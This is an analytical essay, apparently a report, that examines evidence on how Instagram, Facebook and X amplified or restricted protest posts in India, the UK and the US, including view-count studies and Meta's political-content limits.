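Organiser's readers complained of seeing too much of the protest, while the protest's supporters complained that Instagram was hiding it. On July 22, two days after the march, the digital rights group SFLC.in raised concerns about apparent "shadow banning", in which a platform reduces a post's visibility without telling its author. SFLC.in's *Statement on Reports of Shadow Banning* (2026) noted that the reasons remained unclear. *Meta accused of shadow-banning Delhi protest content* (Gupta, 2026) also reported users' complaints that their reach had dropped.

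A drop in reach is weak evidence for the same reason as a rise. Followers may have lost interest, or hundreds of similar videos may have competed for space in their feeds. The warning labels are better evidence because people could see them. Apar Gupta, founder of the Internet Freedom Foundation, said Instagram had put "sensitive content" notices on harmless clips, including some from television broadcasts, according to The Economic Times' *Meta ‘mistakenly’ blocked CJP spokesperson's WhatsApp account amid content-blocking allegations* (2026). But footage of police beating protesters might trigger such a label automatically. Gupta asked Meta to disclose which standard it had applied.

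The evidence of blocking is much stronger, because Instagram told users about it. The CJP's page briefly became unavailable in India on July 22, with a notice saying Meta had complied with a legal request. On July 21, the news outlet Maktoob Media lost a video about coverage of the protest within minutes of uploading it. The notice cited "an automated system" that Instagram had set up to meet India's IT rules. Alt News collected many similar cases and found that the notices did not say who had requested the restriction or what was wrong with the post.

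Blocking also limits the reach of a call to action more than a shadow ban does. If Instagram stops recommending a post, followers can still see and share it. A post blocked in India reaches nobody there by any route on the app, so all three quantities in the two-route model fall to zero.

Two June posts by the CJP's spokesperson, Saurav Das, come closest to this. One was about his arrival in Bengaluru for a peaceful protest, and the other reported that police had cleared a protest in Delhi. Das shared the restriction notices on August 6, after the Delhi sit-in had ended. It isn't clear when the restrictions began, but if they were new, they came too late to keep anyone away from the sit-in.

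Who ordered the blocks is also unclear. Under Section 69A of India's Information Technology Act, the government can order platforms to block content on grounds such as national security and public order. Section 79 gives platforms safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what users post unless they leave up content after learning that it is unlawful. Officials told The Economic Times that the IT ministry had received takedown requests for some protest content but had not received or processed orders against the movement's senior figures. The CJP's page could still have gone down at the request of another authority. Business Today (2026) cites reports that the ministry ordered X to withhold the party's account in May under Section 69A.

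These restrictions affected both the government and its critics. On July 23 Facebook took down a video in which Modi addressed the students for five or six hours. Members of the parliamentary committee also complained of reduced visibility for pro-government pages. But most of the documented cases concern the CJP, opposition politicians, journalists and other critics of the government. SFLC.in's *Statement Against Arbitrary Content Takedown and Account Restrictions* (2026) records that on August 6 Meta restricted the accounts of the Aam Aadmi Party, its leader Arvind Kejriwal and the Alt News co-founder Mohammed Zubair. Lists compiled from complaints are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the rate at which Meta restricts each side's posts. They do establish that Meta blocked political posts in India during these months, but no one has established that there was a secret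 boost.

The accusations continued into the autumn. The News Minute's *Meta meets Congress leaders after protests over bias in content moderation* (2026) reports that the youth wing of Congress accused Meta of restricting Congress leaders' posts while leaving up similar ones from the BJP, and that Meta met the party on November 24. A day later, Dipke claimed that Instagram had removed more than five million political posts between January and June, according to The New Indian Express' *‘Only Modi promoted, over 5 million posts removed’* (2026). Whatever its source, that number covers a period that ended before the march on Parliament and included only the CJP's first six weeks, so it is no better evidence about July than Dubey's 27 million.

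### What Meta told the committee and the government

Organiser acknowledged that Meta denied favouring any political ideology. Meta's fullest public answer concerned Modi's video, which it said it had removed in error. People familiar with Meta's explanation told Singh that an AI filter for fake or edited media had wrongly flagged the recording. That would be a moderation failure on Facebook, and it is not evidence of what Instagram recommends.

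The committee asked for an audit trail of the removal and an explanation of what part Meta's moderation and recommendation systems played in it. It gave companies and ministries ten days to answer its remaining questions in writing, according to IANS (2026). The only reported answers from the August 3 meeting were an expression of regret and an offer to apologise. No written reply showing how Instagram distributed posts about either protest appears to be public.

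The committee then threatened Meta with the loss of its safe harbour unless Mark Zuckerberg apologised within three days, according to The Wire's *After ‘Threat’ From Parliament Panel, Meta Apologises* (2026). Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, apologised to Vaishnaw on August 5.

Over the following days, Meta's staff briefed the IT ministry on how its algorithms work and how it tries to keep them fair. Unnamed sources told Singh that the company had admitted "gaps" in its algorithms. The failures they listed concerned child sexual abuse material and deepfakes, not student protests. On August 9, government sources denied ordering Meta to completely overhaul its algorithm, according to Outlook Business (2026).

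These meetings make NDTV's comparison harder to interpret. On August 6, Singh reported that Meta was willing to review and change its algorithms, and the government announced that platforms had three hours to remove unlawful content, down from 36. The clash in Ranchi came four days later. Under this pressure, Meta might have recommended fewer protest videos in general, which would have reduced the reach of videos from Ranchi but come too late to affect those from Delhi. There is no evidence that Meta did so, but an investigator would need to rule it out.

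Free Press Journal's *Centre Asks Meta To Review Instagram, Facebook Algorithms* (2026) reports that in October the ministry asked Meta to review its ranking so that misleading or out-of-context posts did not get disproportionate visibility. Digital rights advocates feared that this would lead to censorship. Visibility can be judged disproportionate only against a baseline, and a ministry that judged by view totals could treat any successful protest as a fault in the algorithm.

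### Data that would decide between the explanations

Meta could settle much of this with views by source, together with records of how the first viewers reacted to each post and how many people Instagram showed it to next. The competing explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | What Meta's records would show |
|---|---|
| The CJP and large creators had more followers | Followers and reshares supplied most of the difference in views |
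| Viewers cared more about Delhi | Instagram recommended Delhi posts more, in line with stronger early reactions |
| Meta favoured Delhi or muted Ranchi | Delhi posts got more recommendations than Ranchi posts with equally strong early reactions |
| Blocks or labels held Ranchi back | Restrictions on Ranchi posts began before their views fell |

More than one of these could be true. Meta would also need to disclose any changes to its ranking between July 20 and August 10, and who paid for advertisements about either protest. The posts would have to come from a fairer search, with the names, hashtags and languages that people in Ranchi used.

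Instagram users already have some of the evidence, because the app's Insights pages show account holders their own reach. Fortune (2024) reported that five progressive accounts in the United States shared theirs with researchers for a study of Meta's limits on political posts. If the CJP and a few dozen creators who covered both protests did the same, researchers could at least compare how each creator's Delhi and Ranchi videos had performed. That would hold the creator's following roughly constant, unlike NDTV's comparison, which covers only 6,301 posts. Researchers would still need Meta to provide data on the early reactions and the ranking changes, and Parliament's committee is better placed than any researcher to ask for it.

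## X and anti-immigration unrest and rallies in the United Kingdom, 2024 to 2026

In the United Kingdom, the platform's owner has taken part publicly, whereas the dispute in India was about what Meta's software might have done out of sight. Elon Musk, who has more followers on X than anyone else, shared a call to protest during the unrest in Belfast in June 2026. The call came from Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist whose real name is Stephen Yaxley-Lennon. Twitter had banned Robinson, but he got his account back in late 2023, after Musk bought the company.

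People debating the unrest often cite very large view totals. Most of those views were of posts that made false claims about an attacker or commented on immigration. Such posts can make people angry but don't tell them where to gather.

### Southport, 2024

On July 29, 2024, a British 17-year-old killed three girls at a dance class in Southport, in north-west England. Within hours, accounts on X claimed that the killer was a Muslim or an asylum seeker. Amnesty International's *Technical explainer on X's recommender system and the 2024 racist riots* (2025) reports that posts with such speculation had an estimated 27 million views within a day. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fuelling Hate* reports that a post by the influencer Andrew Tate blaming an "illegal migrant" got 15.2 million views. Police soon corrected the claims, but rioters attacked a mosque in Southport, and the violence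 spread to other towns, where mobs tried to burn buildings that housed asylum seekers.

Tate's post, the other speculation about the killer's identity, and Musk's remark on X that "civil war is inevitable" were not calls to action. A post by Lucy Connolly came closer. It urged people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers but gave no time or place. It got 310,000 views, although she had fewer than 9,000 followers. X decided the post did not break its rules, and a court later sentenced her to 31 months in prison.

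At least some of the organising took place on Telegram, a messaging app that The Independent's *How Tommy Robinson's social media presence ballooned following his rally* calls a favourite of the far-right groups behind the riots. Telegram channels show messages mainly to people who have joined them, so the reach of a call to action there depends much more on subscribers and forwarding than on a recommender. X may have spread the anger and Telegram the meeting points, but nobody appears to have linked records of who saw the posts on either app to records of who rioted.

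### Amnesty's 580 million views

Amnesty counted over 580 million views of Robinson's posts on X in the two weeks after the killings. It also examined 292 of his posts and reposts from August 3 to 8 and found that 15% had passed a million views. Robinson had about 900,000 followers at the time. Amnesty concluded that X's recommender had helped his posts reach people who did not follow him.

Robinson's posts very likely reached many people who didn't follow him, but the 580 million views are weaker evidence of this than they seem, because a large following and constant posting can also produce a huge total. Robinson was posting or reposting about 49 times a day, or about 680 times in two weeks. If every follower had seen each post once, that would have produced about 610 million views. No audience sees every post, so many of the views must still have come from other people.

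The 44 posts with over a million views are better evidence, since each had more views than Robinson had followers. Connolly's post is better still, with at least 34 views per follower. But reshares could also have carried these posts to new audiences, and a single repost by a very large account might explain the views on Connolly's. Amnesty acknowledges that resharing and heavier use of X during a crisis could both have raised Robinson's views.

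Amnesty had no records of where the views came from, so it based its case on the ranking code that Twitter published in 2023. That code gave replies far more weight than likes and multiplied the scores of posts by paying subscribers. A post that drew many angry replies could therefore rank highly, and Amnesty found nothing in the ranking model that assessed a post's potential for harm. The recommender could plausibly have spread the rumours this way. However, nobody outside X knows whether the company still used those settings in August 2024, and Amnesty says it could not reconstruct how X ranked posts during the riots.

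Amnesty also misreads how the code handles reports. Like the other weights, the heavy penalty for reports applied to a prediction, in this case the chance that a user would report the post, so the system could have demoted a post before anyone reported it. Amnesty argues instead that the penalty usually takes effect only after users have reported a post that has already gone viral. It is unclear how well the model predicted reports of posts about Southport.

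Amnesty also argues that any like or reply from Musk sent a heavily weighted signal to the ranking model. This claim misreads the weights in the same way, but Musk's reaction could still have made a post more visible, because the system looked for posts that people in a viewer's network had engaged with.

The Independent reported in August 2024 that Robinson had gained 388,000 followers since mid-June, bringing his total to more than 980,000. Some may have found him through recommendations, which would have added to his organic reach for his next rally.

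### The Unite the Kingdom rally, September 2025

Robinson's Unite the Kingdom rally in London drew 150,000 people, according to MacKinnon, writing for HOPE not hate, a group that campaigns against the far right. Musk told the crowd by video, "You either fight back, or you die." The organisers had kept his appearance secret until moments beforehand, so it cannot explain the turnout.

Musk's earlier posts might have helped the London rally, but his August 29 post did not give its date or meeting point. In it, he shared a clip of activists raising flags in Wales and urged people in Britain and Ireland to "rally NOW to save your beautiful countries!"

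The organisers had planned the rally in advance, so supporters had time to tell one another about it through other apps and in person. If X was applying the 48-hour limit in the code it released that month, organisers would have had to keep posting new announcements. No published study appears to have traced which platforms marchers heard about the rally on, or counted views of the announcements separately from Robinson's other posts.

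The crowd was equal to about 15% of Robinson's following in August 2024, compared with about 0.2% for India's Cockroach Janta Party. These comparisons are rough, because Robinson probably had more followers by the time of the rally and many marchers may not have followed him. Still, they suggest that follower counts are a poor guide to how many people a call will bring out. HOPE not hate's *The Global Grift* describes Robinson's online activity as increasingly focused on America, which makes his following an even poorer guide to turnout in London.

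### Belfast, June 2026

On the evening of June 8, 2026, a man was badly injured in a knife attack in north Belfast. Police charged a Sudanese man with attempted murder. A video of the attack spread widely. False claims spread with it, including that the victim was a child, had died or had been beheaded, according to The Journal's *'Civil war is coming'*.

Just after 2 p.m. on Tuesday, Robinson posted a list of protest locations on X. *The far right are stoking the violence in Belfast* (Reilly, 2026) reports that the locations were across the UK. Musk quoted the post and added, "Only by protesting REPEATEDLY and LOUDLY will there be any change!!" Protesters began gathering in Belfast at about 6 p.m. Rioters set a bus on fire shortly after 8:15 p.m. and later burned homes and cars.

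The most viewed posts on X did not all have the same purpose:

| Post | Type | Views |
|---|---|---|
| Robinson's list of protest locations | Call to action | 10.8 million |
| Musk's quote of Robinson's list | Call to action | 9.2 million |
| Robinson's first post about the attack | News or comment | 7 million |
| Conor McGregor, mixed martial artist, on closing Ireland's borders | Political demand | Over 4.1 million |
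| Rupert Lowe, leader of Restore Britain, on "barbarians" | Comment and political demands | 1.7 million |

The first two figures come from The Independent's *Elon Musk accused of amplifying anti-migrant content to more than 60 million* (2026), published three days after the first riots. On June 10, The Journal had counted 8.4 million views for Robinson's list and 6.9 million for Musk's quote, so at least 4.7 million of the combined 20 million views, nearly a quarter, came after Tuesday's protests. Those viewers were too late for the protests Robinson had listed for that evening, though they could have joined a later one.

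Many people who saw the posts probably lived too far away to take part. Most X accounts posting about the Belfast unrest were based outside the UK, and only 4.5% of the posts came from the Republic of Ireland, according to The Irish Times' *Most X accounts posting about Belfast unrest were based outside UK* (2026). These figures cover posters rather than viewers, but they suggest that X's view totals greatly overstate the local audience.

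### WhatsApp, Facebook and local organisers

On WhatsApp, people forwarded a message that listed 26 locations in and around Belfast. It told men to wear dark clothes and "be prepared to fight or be arrested", according to The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Racist riots in Belfast recall the darkest days of the Troubles* (2026). The message was a much more explicit call to violence than Musk's post, though outsiders can't count how many people saw it. A man who received it from a neighbour may also have had more reason to expect people he knew to turn up.

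Even such a specific call did not determine where the violence happened. On Wednesday there was no disorder at most of the 26 locations, although rioters attacked a hotel on the outskirts that had housed asylum seekers. Anonymous posts that day ordered all businesses to close at 11 a.m., and many shops, cafes and pubs did. The Bureau attributes this to residents' experience of loyalist paramilitaries, armed groups that emerged during Northern Ireland's decades of conflict and want it to stay in the United Kingdom. People took the threat seriously because of what they thought those groups might do, and view counts do not measure that.

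People also used Facebook to organise. McDermott (2026), in *This week's unrest in Belfast was a masterclass*, describes saving posts on Facebook and X from early on Tuesday, hours before the violence. GNET's *Spreading Fire* (2025) reports that during the previous summer's unrest in Ballymena, also in Northern Ireland, local Facebook accounts explained how to identify migrants' homes and helped people organise in their neighbourhoods.

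Robinson published his first post about the attack on X and, one minute later, on Telegram. In *From posts to protests*, O'Connor, Manzi and Venkataramakrishnan (2026) report that the post received 7 million views on X and 20,000 on Telegram. They caution that the smaller Telegram audience was probably a different group, since extremists often use Telegram to organise offline. They also found AI-generated posters promoting the Belfast protests and white nationalist clubs trying to build support on the chat app Discord.

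Police reported "significant co-ordination" on social media, both within Northern Ireland and from outside the island. They had no evidence "at this stage" that paramilitaries had orchestrated the violence, according to The Irish Times' *A visual timeline of how foreign agitators helped spark racist riots* (2026). The Bureau, however, argued that the riots could not have happened without at least tacit paramilitary support.

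Colm Walsh, a criminologist at Queen's University Belfast, saw similarities with Ballymena, where he had found frustration over housing and distrust of public services. He thought social media could bring people onto the streets but was unsure how well anyone was coordinating them. Just Security reported that local human rights groups had warned for weeks of an imminent risk of widespread racist violence. This makes it hard to blame the riots entirely on posts from abroad, but those posts may still have made them larger.

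### The 115 million views

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that campaigns against online hate, examined 92 posts by Musk, Robinson and Lowe about the Belfast protests. The posts had 115.4 million views, and Musk's accounted for 64 million of them, or 55%.

The Center's chief executive, Imran Ahmed, said that no individual had done more than Musk to spread such content on X. That may be true, but a sample of three accounts chosen for their prominence cannot establish it. Musk received 55% of the three accounts' views, but other accounts could have had large audiences too. Robinson's list and Musk's quote of it together accounted for about 17% of the 115 million views. The sample may include other calls to action, but it also includes general comment on immigration.

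The "more than 60 million" in The Independent's headline is a count of views, though readers could also mistake it for the number of people Musk reached.

The Center also found 3,932 replies calling for violence against immigrants. Of these, 2,685 were to Robinson's posts, 1,008 to Lowe's and 239 to Musk's. Musk had more than half the views but about 6% of these replies, so views are a poor measure of how many calls for violence a post attracts. His audience may be broader and more international, or people who wanted to call for violence may have preferred to do it under Robinson's posts.

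### A following, a quote or a recommendation

Musk had 240 million followers at the time, according to The Standard's *Newly minted trillionaire Musk under fire over Belfast riots*. The 9.2 million views of his quote could have come entirely from fewer than 4% of them, or mostly from people who didn't follow him but had it recommended to them by X. Even the views from followers could have depended on the recommender, since it also ranks posts from followed accounts.

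Musk's quote also added to Robinson's view total, since some people presumably saw the quote, opened Robinson's original and reposted it to their own followers. Many of Musk's viewers may have already seen the list, so his quote did not necessarily bring it to 9.2 million new people.

An owner's account can therefore have great influence without special treatment. Someone else with 240 million followers could have given Robinson a similar boost by quoting him. Unlike other users, Musk can also order changes to the recommender that distributes his posts. To find out whether he used that power during the unrest, investigators would need records of where the views came from and of any changes to X's settings that week.

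### Did X boost Musk's posts in July 2024?

Timothy Graham and Mark Andrejevic, two Australian academics, looked for signs that X had favoured Musk before the 2024 US presidential election. They tracked his posts from January 1 to October 25, 2024, and found a sharp change in mid-July. After that, average views of his posts rose 138%, compared with 57% for a group of other prominent political accounts, according to The Independent. Business Insider reports that the group included Donald Trump Jr. and Tucker Carlson on the right, and Kamala Harris and Bernie Sanders on the left.

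| | Musk | Comparison accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Views | +138% | +57% |
| Likes | +186% | +130% |
| Retweets | +238% | +152% |
| Likes per view (derived) | +20% | +46% |
| Retweets per view (derived) | +42% | +61% |

Graham and Andrejevic dated the change to around July 13, when Musk endorsed Donald Trump. But Musk did so shortly after a gunman tried to kill Trump at a rally in Pennsylvania, as pictures of the wounded candidate spread across social media (Miller, 2024, *Musk's Endorsement of Trump Suggests X Won't Remain "Politically Neutral"*). Eight days later, Joe Biden withdrew from the race. Interest in political accounts would probably have risen in those weeks even if X had changed nothing.

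The report's abstract, quoted in Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, describes a shift across every account examined and suggests that X made a platform-wide change. A sudden rise in public interest could have had the same effect. An X user made a similar objection in a note archived in Birdwatch Archive's *Birdwatch Note Rating* (2024), adding that views of Republican accounts were already rising before the shooting. The note is a weak source by itself, but the timing does make it harder to attribute the shift to a change by X.

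The comparison accounts help with this problem because they were exposed to the same news. Musk's view counts rose to 2.38 times their earlier level and the other accounts' to 1.57 times, so his multiple was about 52% higher. But unlike the other account holders, Musk owned X and had just become one of Trump's most prominent supporters. The endorsement could have made people more curious about him without any change to the recommender.

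The last two rows of the table are a rough check, because they combine average growth rates. Both groups got more likes and retweets per view after mid-July, which suggests that viewers had become keener on political posts. Musk's views grew more than the others', but his likes and retweets per view grew less. This might be because X pushed his posts to less interested people, or because many people came to see what he was saying but didn't like it enough to share it.

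Tech Policy Press' *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* rightly calls the findings preliminary. Musk's posts about rockets and cars could provide a further test. If X had boosted his whole account, views of those posts should have risen sharply too, whereas interest in the election should have raised views mainly of his political posts.

The evidence is better for a boost to Musk's tweets in February 2023. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (Gravino, Lo Sardo and Brugnoli, 2024) found that views of his tweets jumped from February 13 to 16, just after he announced changes to the recommender. The chance that a view would lead to a like did not change, so the tweets had not become unusually appealing. Views of President Biden's tweets showed no similar jump. Musk denied press accounts of what had happened, but agreed that Twitter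 was adjusting its recommender.

The February findings rely on a single comparison account, and some people may have sought out Musk's tweets. But a four-day jump during known changes to the system is harder to attribute to other causes than a lasting rise that began on the day of an assassination attempt. The February findings make it plausible that Twitter could boost its owner's account. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* found that accounts close to Musk had more visibility that month. It also notes that the 2023 code had a label for Musk's own tweets, though the label was probably for testing and monitoring.

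If X did boost Musk in July 2024, the boost could have carried over to his posts about the Southport riots, which began later that month. Neither study covers June 2026, so neither can show whether X favoured his posts about Belfast.

### Official findings and the free-speech objection

Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, wrote to the government in October 2024 about the Southport riots. In an explainer, Amnesty quotes Ofcom's conclusion that posts appeared "to have contributed to the significant violent disorder". Ofcom also found that accounts with over 100,000 followers had spread false claims about the attacker. The Center for Countering Digital Hate says its research led Ofcom to see a "clear connection" between the posts and the riots. If so, Ofcom's conclusion and the Center's research are not fully independent evidence.

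In July 2025, a House of Commons committee concluded that social media companies' business models had encouraged the spread of misinformation after the killings, according to Amnesty International's *X's design and policy choices created fertile ground for inflammatory, racist narratives*. This incentive helps explain why a recommender might favour false claims, but neither the committee's conclusion nor Ofcom's conclusion about the disorder shows how much of the audience for those claims came from the recommender.

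X did not reply to Amnesty's letter of July 18, 2025, which set out its allegations and asked whether X had taken emergency measures during the riots. Dawn reported that Musk had not responded directly either. Roth recounts in *The anti-hate group sued by Musk releases another damning report on X* that Musk sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in 2023. A judge dismissed the case in 2024.

Musk complains more broadly that Britain punishes people for what they say. MacKinnon reports that Musk has called the country a "police state". In December 2025, he called it a "prison island" after a court jailed a man whose posts had urged people to burn down hotels housing immigrants. That explicit call for arson makes the case a poor example for his argument.

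The objection is stronger for the view totals. The 115 million views the Center counted include views of Lowe's demands for mass deportations and an end to mass immigration, which are political positions that people may lawfully support. Musk's words about protesting "REPEATEDLY and LOUDLY" were not a call for violence. A regulator that used the full total as evidence of incitement would be including a good deal of ordinary political speech.

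Amnesty wants X to demote posts that pose "human rights risks" without waiting for users to report them. Such a rule might have slowed the rumours about Southport, but a system that predicts risk could also demote posts promoting a peaceful march because its subject makes people angry. Declining to recommend a post is still much less severe than jailing its author, and X already decides which posts to recommend. The timing of a call to action also matters. Robinson published his list less than a day after a shocking attack in a city that had seen anti-migrant violence in each of the previous two summers.

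*After Belfast riots, UK reminds social platforms* (Cooper, 2026) reports that Ofcom reminded platforms of their legal duties on hateful content after the riots began. Amnesty had already urged Ofcom to ask X how it had configured its recommender during the 2024 riots. Ofcom cannot punish X for what it did then, but Amnesty argues that the regulator can still request the information to help supervise the company now.

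## What happened when platforms limited or removed political posts

Ofcom would need X's records to learn how the recommender treated posts about Southport. Outsiders can learn more without such records when a platform changes a rule on a known date. If a group's posts reach half as many people after the change and its follower count has stayed the same, the new rule is a likely cause. Researchers call this a natural experiment because an event they did not arrange changed one thing while most others stayed the same.

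Often something else changes too. Suppose the tenants' group's posts normally reach 2,000 followers and 3,000 strangers in a week, and that followers react more readily than strangers (7 reactions per 100 people compared with 2). With invented figures, three bad weeks might look like this:

| What happened | Followers reached | Strangers reached | Reactions per 100 people reached |
|---|---|---|---|
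| Normal week | 2,000 | 3,000 | 4 |
| The platform removes the posts | 0 | 0 | None |
| The platform stops recommending political posts | 2,000 | 200 | 6.5 |
| People lose interest in rent | 1,200 | 800 | 2 |

Removal is the easiest to prove because anyone can open the group's profile and see that the posts are gone. The last two weeks, with totals of 2,200 and 2,000, are much harder to tell apart. If the platform stops recommending the posts, the group mostly loses viewers who don't follow it, and the remaining viewers are more interested. If people lose interest, followers also scroll past the posts, and the recommender shows them to fewer people outside the group's following because early reactions are weak.

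Comparing accounts can provide a further check on whether a platform's rule caused a drop in reach. A rule against recommending politics should reduce the reach of many political accounts at once, but not that of recipe accounts. The end of an election campaign could produce the same pattern, so it also helps to see whether reach recovers when the platform drops the rule.

### Meta's limits and their reversal

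Meta introduced limits on political content and later dropped them. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, traces the policy to February 2021, when the company began testing a reduction in political content on Facebook in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia. Mark Zuckerberg said users had complained that politics was taking over their feeds. That August, Meta gave less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. It extended the tests to more countries in the autumn and announced the policy worldwide in July 2022. Because the change affected ranking, it could reduce a post's reach even among people who followed its author.

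On February 9, 2024, Meta announced a narrower rule for Instagram and Threads. The apps would stop recommending political posts from accounts a user did not follow, unless the user changed a setting. In the two-route model, this reduces *a*, the recommendation rate, without changing direct views. Instagram also stopped suggesting political accounts to follow, which would make it harder for a new group to build an audience for later calls to action.

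Meta said political content could include "social topics that affect a group of people and/or society at large". A rent rally would almost certainly qualify. Iyer (2024) reports in *Report Finds Meta’s Approach to Political Content Reduces Reach for Activist Accounts* that Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said it was not the company's place to amplify political news. Over 200 creators objected in an open letter organised by the advocacy group Accountable Tech, and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn accused Instagram of suppressing political content months before a presidential election.

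Meta reversed the policy in January 2025. Mosseri said that many people had made clear they wanted political content, and that it had "proven impractical to draw a red line" around what counted as political (The Washington Times, 2025). Users could now choose to see less political content, a standard amount (the default) or more. Engadget's *Threads and Instagram will recommend political content after all* described the reversal as one of several changes that looked like attempts to win favour with President-elect Donald Trump. That may be so, but the difficulty of defining political content is also a believable reason, since a post about a flooded street could be local news or a complaint about the council.

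### Five accounts on Instagram

Accountable Tech's *Meta's Political Content Limit Causes Steep Drop in Reach for Accounts* (2024) gives the best-known estimate of the 2024 rule's effect, a 65% fall in reach. The group obtained figures from five accounts with almost 13.5 million followers between them: Hillary Clinton, the media company Feminist, the Human Rights Campaign, the LGBTQ organisation GLAAD and Field Team 6, which registers Democratic voters. Some of their posts were close to calls to action, such as one by Field Team 6 about places to register voters in person in California.

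Each account supplied its weekly reach and the number of posts, stories and reels it had published from March 8 to May 24, 2024. Accountable Tech divided reach by the number of items and fitted a trend line for each account. On average, reach per item fell each week by 6.5% of its first-week level, or 65% over ten weeks.

An unusually good first week would therefore exaggerate the whole decline. Meta reportedly began applying the rule in the week of March 18, so the data cover little more than a week before it. Accountable Tech could not go back further because Instagram shows account holders only three months of figures.

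Dividing reach by the number of items may also be misleading. If an account reaches a million people with ten items one week and the same million with twenty the next, its reach per item halves even though its audience hasn't shrunk.

The accounts were also few, large and broadly on the same political side, and a group campaigning against the rule had chosen them. Meta told Bloomberg that other factors could explain the decline and that reach often goes up and down. Accountable Tech had no comparison group to test this explanation. Figures from some sports or cookery accounts over the same 11 weeks would have helped, as would separate figures for followers and non-followers. The rule against recommending political posts very probably reduced their reach, but the 65% figure is not a reliable estimate of how much.

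### Italian politicians on Facebook

In a much larger study, Fabio Giglietto collected 2,529,933 Facebook posts by 901 Italian accounts from January 2021 to November 2025. He used the Meta Content Library, which gives approved researchers view counts for public posts. The accounts included members of parliament, prominent politicians outside parliament, and pages he calls extremist. Those pages span the political spectrum and mainly express distrust of institutions, the media and COVID-19 vaccines.

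Meta never confirmed when the policy reached Italy, so Giglietto first had to find the dates in the data. He used two algorithms that look for breaks, which are points where a series moves to a new level and stays there. In an invented example, the tenants' group gets 100, 110, 90, 50, 45 and 55 views per post over six weeks. A single average of 75 fits these figures badly, with squared errors that add up to 4,000. Splitting the series after the third week gives averages of 100 and 50 and reduces the total to 250. An algorithm would mark a break there because the fit improves so much. It also needs a limit or penalty on the number of breaks, or it could split the series every week and get a perfect fit.

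Giglietto ran both algorithms on views, reactions, shares and comments for the 281 members of parliament who had won seats in both 2018 and 2022. Because the group stayed the same, new arrivals could not cause a break. He grouped nearby breaks and kept only the groups that both algorithms had found. After he merged two groups from the autumn of 2021, three remained: September 19, 2021, January 1, 2023, and March 9, 2025. He then compared average views per post in the periods between them and checked whether the other accounts followed the same pattern.

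| Accounts | January to September 2021 | September 2021 to December 2022 | January 2023 to March 2025 | From March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elected members | 53,368 | 26,079 | 14,869 | 34,918 |
| Members first elected in 2022 | 27,523 | 17,672 | 13,424 | 40,809 |
| Prominent politicians outside parliament | 84,670 | 49,262 | 36,153 | 58,187 |
| "Extremist" accounts | 12,529 | 12,075 | 9,484 | 9,218 |

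Re-elected members lost 72% of their views per post by the third period, then recovered to 65% of the original level. New members ended with more views per post than they had at the start, but they had gained a seat in the meantime.

The rise in 2025 is the best evidence that Meta's policy was responsible. It began two months after Meta announced a gradual reversal, and all three groups of politicians gained. The first fall came ten months before the supposed worldwide launch, but it fits Meta's expansion of the tests in the autumn of 2021. Lost followers are an unlikely explanation for that fall, because members of parliament would have had to lose half their followers in a few weeks, although Giglietto does not report follower counts over time.

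The January 2023 break is the strongest statistically and the hardest to explain. Italy had held a general election in September 2022, and views had risen around it. Giglietto leans towards thinking that Meta suspended the policy for the election and then restored it, but people may have stopped paying attention to politicians after the election.

Reaction rates are a rough test of whether people had lost interest in the posts. Re-elected members got about 18 reactions per 1,000 views in the first period and 26 in the second. The rate would rise like this if Facebook had stopped showing their posts to the least interested people, but it should then have fallen when Facebook brought those people back in 2025. Instead, it rose to 34. Advertising complicates this test because the library combines paid and unpaid views. If politicians bought fewer advertisements, their views would fall and their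 reaction rate would probably rise. Giglietto thinks advertising is unlikely to explain the main results, partly because views fell for groups with different budgets.

The study also has no comparison group of non-political pages. Recommended posts were taking up a growing part of Facebook's feed in these years, at least in the United States, which left less room for followed pages of any kind. If non-political Italian pages, such as recipe pages, had lost 30% of their views per post by the third period, the expected level for re-elected members without the policy would have been about 37,400 views per post, and the policy would account for the 60% fall from that level.

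The "extremist" accounts' views per post fell by only 24%, and their total weekly views rose from 43.4 million to 49.3 million because they posted 61.5% more often. Re-elected members' total weekly views fell from 127.5 million to 25.1 million, partly because they posted less. Giglietto suggests the policy may have worked least well against its most plausible targets. However, Meta said it was targeting political content, and its classifier may not have treated posts about vaccines or lifestyle as political. Posting more often may also have lowered the "extremist" accounts' average views per post, regardless of the policy.

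### The suspension of the No Kings account

Neither study covers removal, which affects followers as well as strangers. On October 17, 2026, the No Kings Coalition, which organises protests against President Trump, held events across the United States to encourage early voting in the midterm elections. Instagram suspended the coalition's account at about 1:30 p.m. Eastern time. In a letter to Zuckerberg, the No Kings Coalition (2026) wrote that the page became visible again at 3:03 p.m. but that its staff could not use it until 5:41 p.m.

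Meta admitted the error the same day, but its explanation changed. Its spokesperson Andy Stone first said that No Kings had triggered automated systems by posting, sharing or commenting very often. The coalition replied that it had posted only a handful of times in the previous 24 hours (Legum, 2026, *Meta shuts down "No Kings" account during major anti-Trump protest*). On Sunday, Stone said the trigger was instead a tool built on Anthropic's AI model Claude that had been opening profiles, posts and hashtags at about four times the normal rate, in bursts that resembled bot activity (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Meta Says Claude AI Tool Triggered No Kings Instagram Suspension*).

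Stone's second explanation is more specific and could be true, since engineers often revise a first guess. The coalition has asked for Meta's security logs, which would show whether the system acted by itself, and has also asked about contacts with the Trump administration. When Legum put a similar question to Meta, the company referred him to Stone's second explanation and didn't answer the question. CREW, a government watchdog group, has requested records on whether the administration was involved (CREW, 2026).

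Legum lists the suspension among several "errors" that affected Trump's critics, including Albanian groups protesting against a resort planned by Trump's son-in-law. Like the complaints in India, this list cannot show that Meta makes more mistakes against one side. In a better-documented case from October 2025, the US attorney general at the time said the Justice Department had asked Meta to take down a Facebook page about sightings of immigration agents in Chicago, and Meta did so. The company therefore acts on some requests from the administration, though nobody has produced one about No Kings.

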